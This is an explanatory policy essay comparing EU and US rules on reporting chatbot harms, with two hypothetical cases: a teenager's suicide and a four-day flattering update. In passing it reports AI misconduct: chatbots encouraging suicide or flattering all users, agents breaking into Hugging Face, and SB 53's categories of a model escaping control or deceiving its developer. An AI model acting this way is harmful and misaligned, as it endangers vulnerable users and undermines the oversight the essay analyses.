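The European Commission's 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) sets deadlines in days, which Article 55 does not. The code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, so it must show the Commission another adequate way of complying with Article 55.

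A company that has signed the code must send an initial report within 10 days of learning, or suspecting "with reasonable likelihood", that its model contributed to a death. The limit is 15 days for serious harm to someone's physical or mental health. The company must then update the report at least every four weeks and file a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report must analyse what the user typed, what the model wrote and which safeguards failed.

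Signatories must also look for incidents in police reports, the news, social media and research, and tell users how to report them. Allan Brooks, for example, complained to OpenAI's support staff. If OpenAI received a similar complaint today, and it described harm serious enough to qualify, the 15 days would arguably start on the day it arrived. If support staff failed to pass it on, the company could breach its commitments.

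The first disputes over reporting have been about computer security. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI filed no formal report on an incident known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. It adds that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. By October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) was describing such cases as the first test of enforcement. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the break-in by OpenAI's agents at the software platform Hugging Face was reportable, but that companies may not have to report future incidents of this kind. Lawyers are likely to disagree even more about whether companies must report a conversation.

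### The delayed rules on high-risk systems

The EU AI Act has stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those meant for hiring, credit scoring or assessing students. Article 72 requires their providers to collect and analyse data on how a system performs for as long as it is in use. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents, usually to the authorities of the country where the incident happened. Those authorities then have seven days to take appropriate measures.

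Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its intended purpose. A general-purpose chatbot does not become high-risk just because an employer asks it about a job applicant, but a hiring tool that another company builds on the same model is high-risk.

Articles 72 and 73 formally began to apply in August 2026. However, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. These rules now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, the reporting duty applies to almost nothing. Most systems already on the market by those dates will be exempt from the rules unless their design later changes significantly. The Commission's template for monitoring plans is not due until September 2027.

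The same regulation gives the AI Office more power over chatbots. The office becomes the only supervisor of most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, as is the case with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It can inspect offices in the EU, question staff and order a company to comply with the Act. If the company refuses, the office can charge it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. The office must publish its final decisions, so the public may eventually learn about a violation even though the original incident report stays confidential.

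Article 73 also has a rule that would be useful for chatbots in general. While investigating an incident, a provider may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause until it has told the authorities. The draft guidance mentions software updates and changes to log files. The rule need not delay an urgent repair, because the provider can notify the authorities first and keep a copy of the faulty version for investigators to test.

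### ChatGPT and the Digital Services Act

On 31 August 2026, ChatGPT became the first chatbot on the EU's list of digital services that face stricter safety rules, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026). The rules are part of the Digital Services Act, which lawmakers wrote for very large online platforms and search engines. They will apply to ChatGPT four months after OpenAI receives formal notice, so around the end of 2026.

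OpenAI will then have to assess at least once a year how the service might harm minors, public health and people's mental well-being, among other things. It must reduce the risks it finds, pay for an independent audit, and publish versions of the assessment and the audit report. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. If these duties cover ordinary conversations as well as web searches, the law comes closer than any other discussed here to requiring the kind of review that chatbots need. But each company does its own assessment, and assessments can be a year apart even though the product can change in a day.

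### American laws on frontier models

California's SB 53 covers frontier models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Four kinds of event count as a "critical safety incident", according to an analysis by the California State Assembly and the forum summary *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*:

- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
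- The developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely.

A catastrophe means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert help with weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. The definition would not cover a chatbot that encouraged 100 people to kill themselves in 100 separate conversations.

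Developers have 15 days to report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law*. The state can share these reports with the governor, the legislature and the federal government, but the reports are exempt from California's public records law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025). The law also lets members of the public report incidents, according to the text published by the California Legislature. A bereaved parent could report a death this way, but it would still have to fit one of the four categories of incident.

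New York's RAISE Act is similar but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state has already opened registration for the developers the act covers. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It requires independent audits from 2028, which the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes as the first under any state law. Whether the audits help chatbot users will depend on whether they cover more than catastrophic risks.

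### Laws on companion chatbots

Two states regulate what happens in conversations. California's SB 243 defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. The law exempts products that companies use only for purposes such as customer service. The definition doesn't require a company to market its chatbot as a companion, so ChatGPT may well qualify.

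Chatbot operators in California must tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must also have a procedure to stop the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that it is not human.

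New York's law has similar requirements about suicide, and it requires reminders to adults as well as minors that the chatbot is not human. But its definition is narrower, covering systems designed to simulate a sustained relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. A provider could argue that its general-purpose chatbot does these things only when users want it to. The state's attorney general enforces the law, and users cannot sue under it.

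Neither state requires operators to report individual cases of harm. From July 2027, operators in California must report how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous year, along with their procedures for handling suicidal thoughts. The state's Office of Suicide Prevention will put these figures on its website.

Publishing the number of crisis referrals is an improvement on confidential reports, but the number will be hard to interpret. Suppose 10,000 users of each of two chatbots mention suicide once. One chatbot refers 9,000 of them to a crisis service and the other refers 5,000. The second performs much worse, but its lower figure could make it look as if fewer of its users were in danger. To compare the two, reviewers would also need to know how many conversations called for a referral.

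### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, can demand information without accusing anyone of breaking the law. On 11 September 2025, it ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to describe how their chatbots affect children and teenagers. It asked how the companies test for harm before and after release, how they make money from users' engagement and what they tell parents.

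The companies had to answer these questions, but the orders did not require them to change any product, and a study of this kind does not itself lead to a fine. It normally ends in a public report, which can take years. The FTC ordered a similar study of social media and video services in December 2020 and published the results in September 2024. The FTC can separately decide to use what it learns to start an enforcement case.

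### Two events under every law

#### A teenager's death

Suppose a 16-year-old boy talks to a general-purpose chatbot for seven months, increasingly about suicide, and then kills himself. His parents find the conversations and write to the provider, a large company that has signed the European code.

If the family lives in the EU, the provider has ten days to send the AI Office an initial report, provided it thinks there is a reasonable likelihood that the chatbot contributed. This is a lower standard than the parents would have to meet in court. The Commission has said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice. A company that expects a lawsuit has a reason to decide that the standard for reporting is not met. If it does, the public will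 not find out, and the AI Office may not either.

If the parents never open their son's account, the provider may never learn that he has died. It sees only that the conversations stopped, as they would have if he had lost interest.

If the family lives in California, nobody has to report the death. It is not a critical safety incident, because a chatbot that encourages suicide is not, on any natural reading, out of its developer's control. The parents could sue under SB 243 if the provider violated it and the violation harmed their son. Outside a lawsuit, his conversations would appear only in the yearly count of crisis referrals, and only if the chatbot made any. By OpenAI's account, ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times, so one teenager might add over 100 to that count.

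#### Four days of flattery

Now suppose the same provider releases an update that makes its chatbot praise every user's ideas, much as OpenAI did in April 2025. Hundreds of millions of people use the chatbot for four days before the provider withdraws the update. Nobody knows of a specific person it injured.

The provider would have no serious incident to report. The European code recognises a "near miss", where a serious incident could have happened but did not. However, signatories report near misses only as part of a pattern connected to an actual incident.

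The code also requires each signatory to give the AI Office a Model Report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. The signatory must update the report before releasing any deliberate change that materially undermines this explanation. Risks to public mental health are among those that signatories should consider, so a change that makes a model much more flattering could require an update. But the provider has to notice the problem first. OpenAI thought it was releasing an improvement in April 2025, so a company in that position would probably have seen no reason to update its report.

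The AI Act also bans purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. That ban is hard to apply to an accidental side effect of training. The American companion laws allow a chatbot to flatter all its users as long as it follows the rules on suicide, breaks and disclosure.

| Law | Teenager's death | Four-day update |
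| --- | --- | --- |
| Article 55 and the code | Report within 10 days of learning that the model was involved | No incident report unless the provider learns that someone suffered serious harm |
| Articles 72 and 73 | Nothing, because the chatbot is not high-risk | Nothing |
| Digital Services Act (if it covers the chatbot) | At most, part of a yearly risk assessment | At most, part of a yearly risk assessment |
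| Frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois | Probably no report | Probably no report |
| California SB 243 | No report of the death, but a yearly count of crisis referrals and a possible lawsuit | Nothing |
| New York's companion law | No report, but a possible penalty if the operator had no procedure for suicidal users | Nothing |
| FTC | No duty to report, but it may demand records | No duty to report, but it may demand records |

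Chatbots cause several other harms, and none of these laws requires companies to report individual cases of them. It does not count as a serious incident when a user gradually stops seeing her friends, or when a user grieves because a company retired the model he confided in. Companies also do not have to report it when an applicant loses a job because a chatbot invented a conviction.

### Should companies have to report more?

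*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* argues that the existing duties are too narrow. It criticizes the American frontier laws for covering only catastrophic harms, security breaches and losses of control at a handful of developers. It adds that the EU's definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that people would ordinarily call serious, and that reports go to different authorities with no requirement to combine or publish them.

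The first criticism is clearly right about chatbots, though lawmakers wrote the frontier laws for a different purpose. SB 53 may work well against the theft of a dangerous model but do nothing to protect a suicidal teenager. The complaint about scattered reports is weaker than it was, because Article 73 requires national authorities to notify the Commission of every serious incident, and the main chatbot providers will now report directly to the AI Office. The Commission could therefore combine the reports, but the articles on reporting do not require it to publish the results.

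The first argument against broader duties is the volume of incidents. The Commission argues in its draft guidance that without a narrow definition, authorities would receive many reports that call for no action. The numbers for chatbots support this concern. At OpenAI's estimated rate, about 630,000 ChatGPT users a week show signs of psychosis or mania. If ChatGPT had contributed to serious harm in only one in 1,000 of these cases, OpenAI would have about 630 incidents a week to investigate. The code lets companies combine similar incidents in one report, but someone still has to investigate each one.

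Cost is a related objection, and it has already influenced the law. The EU justified its delays partly by saying that late standards and unprepared national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. This argument is reasonable for small companies that build on someone else's model, but less persuasive for the largest providers, which already run classifiers on their traffic and employ people to read what the classifiers flag.

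Privacy is a harder problem. A full report under the code describes what the user typed, which in a suicide case may be the most private thing that person ever wrote. To find unreported deaths, a company might have to identify its users and check whether they are still alive. Many people would reasonably object to that, and a broader duty to report would give companies a stronger reason to do it.

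It is also often unclear whether a chatbot caused the harm. The test in the draft guidance is whether the harm would probably have happened anyway, which may be impossible to determine when a boy who was already depressed had talked to the chatbot for seven months. The code's lower standard helps because a regulator that wants early warnings needs reports of suspected cases before anyone has proved that the chatbot caused the harm.

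Regular statistics would avoid much of this difficulty. A provider could publish how many conversations about suicide its chatbot had, what share of them included a bad reply, and how it measured both. Nobody would have to establish what caused a particular death, and no private conversation would leave the company. OpenAI already publishes regular figures on child exploitation material. Figures on suicide conversations would still need an independent check, because a provider could improve them by changing its definition of a bad reply.

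Lawmakers could require a report whenever a provider withdraws or reverses an update because of how the chatbot behaved. This would have covered the four days of flattery, which statistics on suicide would not have revealed. Because the company's own decision would trigger the report, regulators would not have to prove that anyone was hurt, and withdrawals are rare enough that the reports would not overwhelm them. But a company might leave a bad update in place to avoid reporting it. Lawmakers could reduce that temptation by also requiring a report when a provider knowingly keeps a seriously faulty version in service, although regulators would then have to find out what the company knew.
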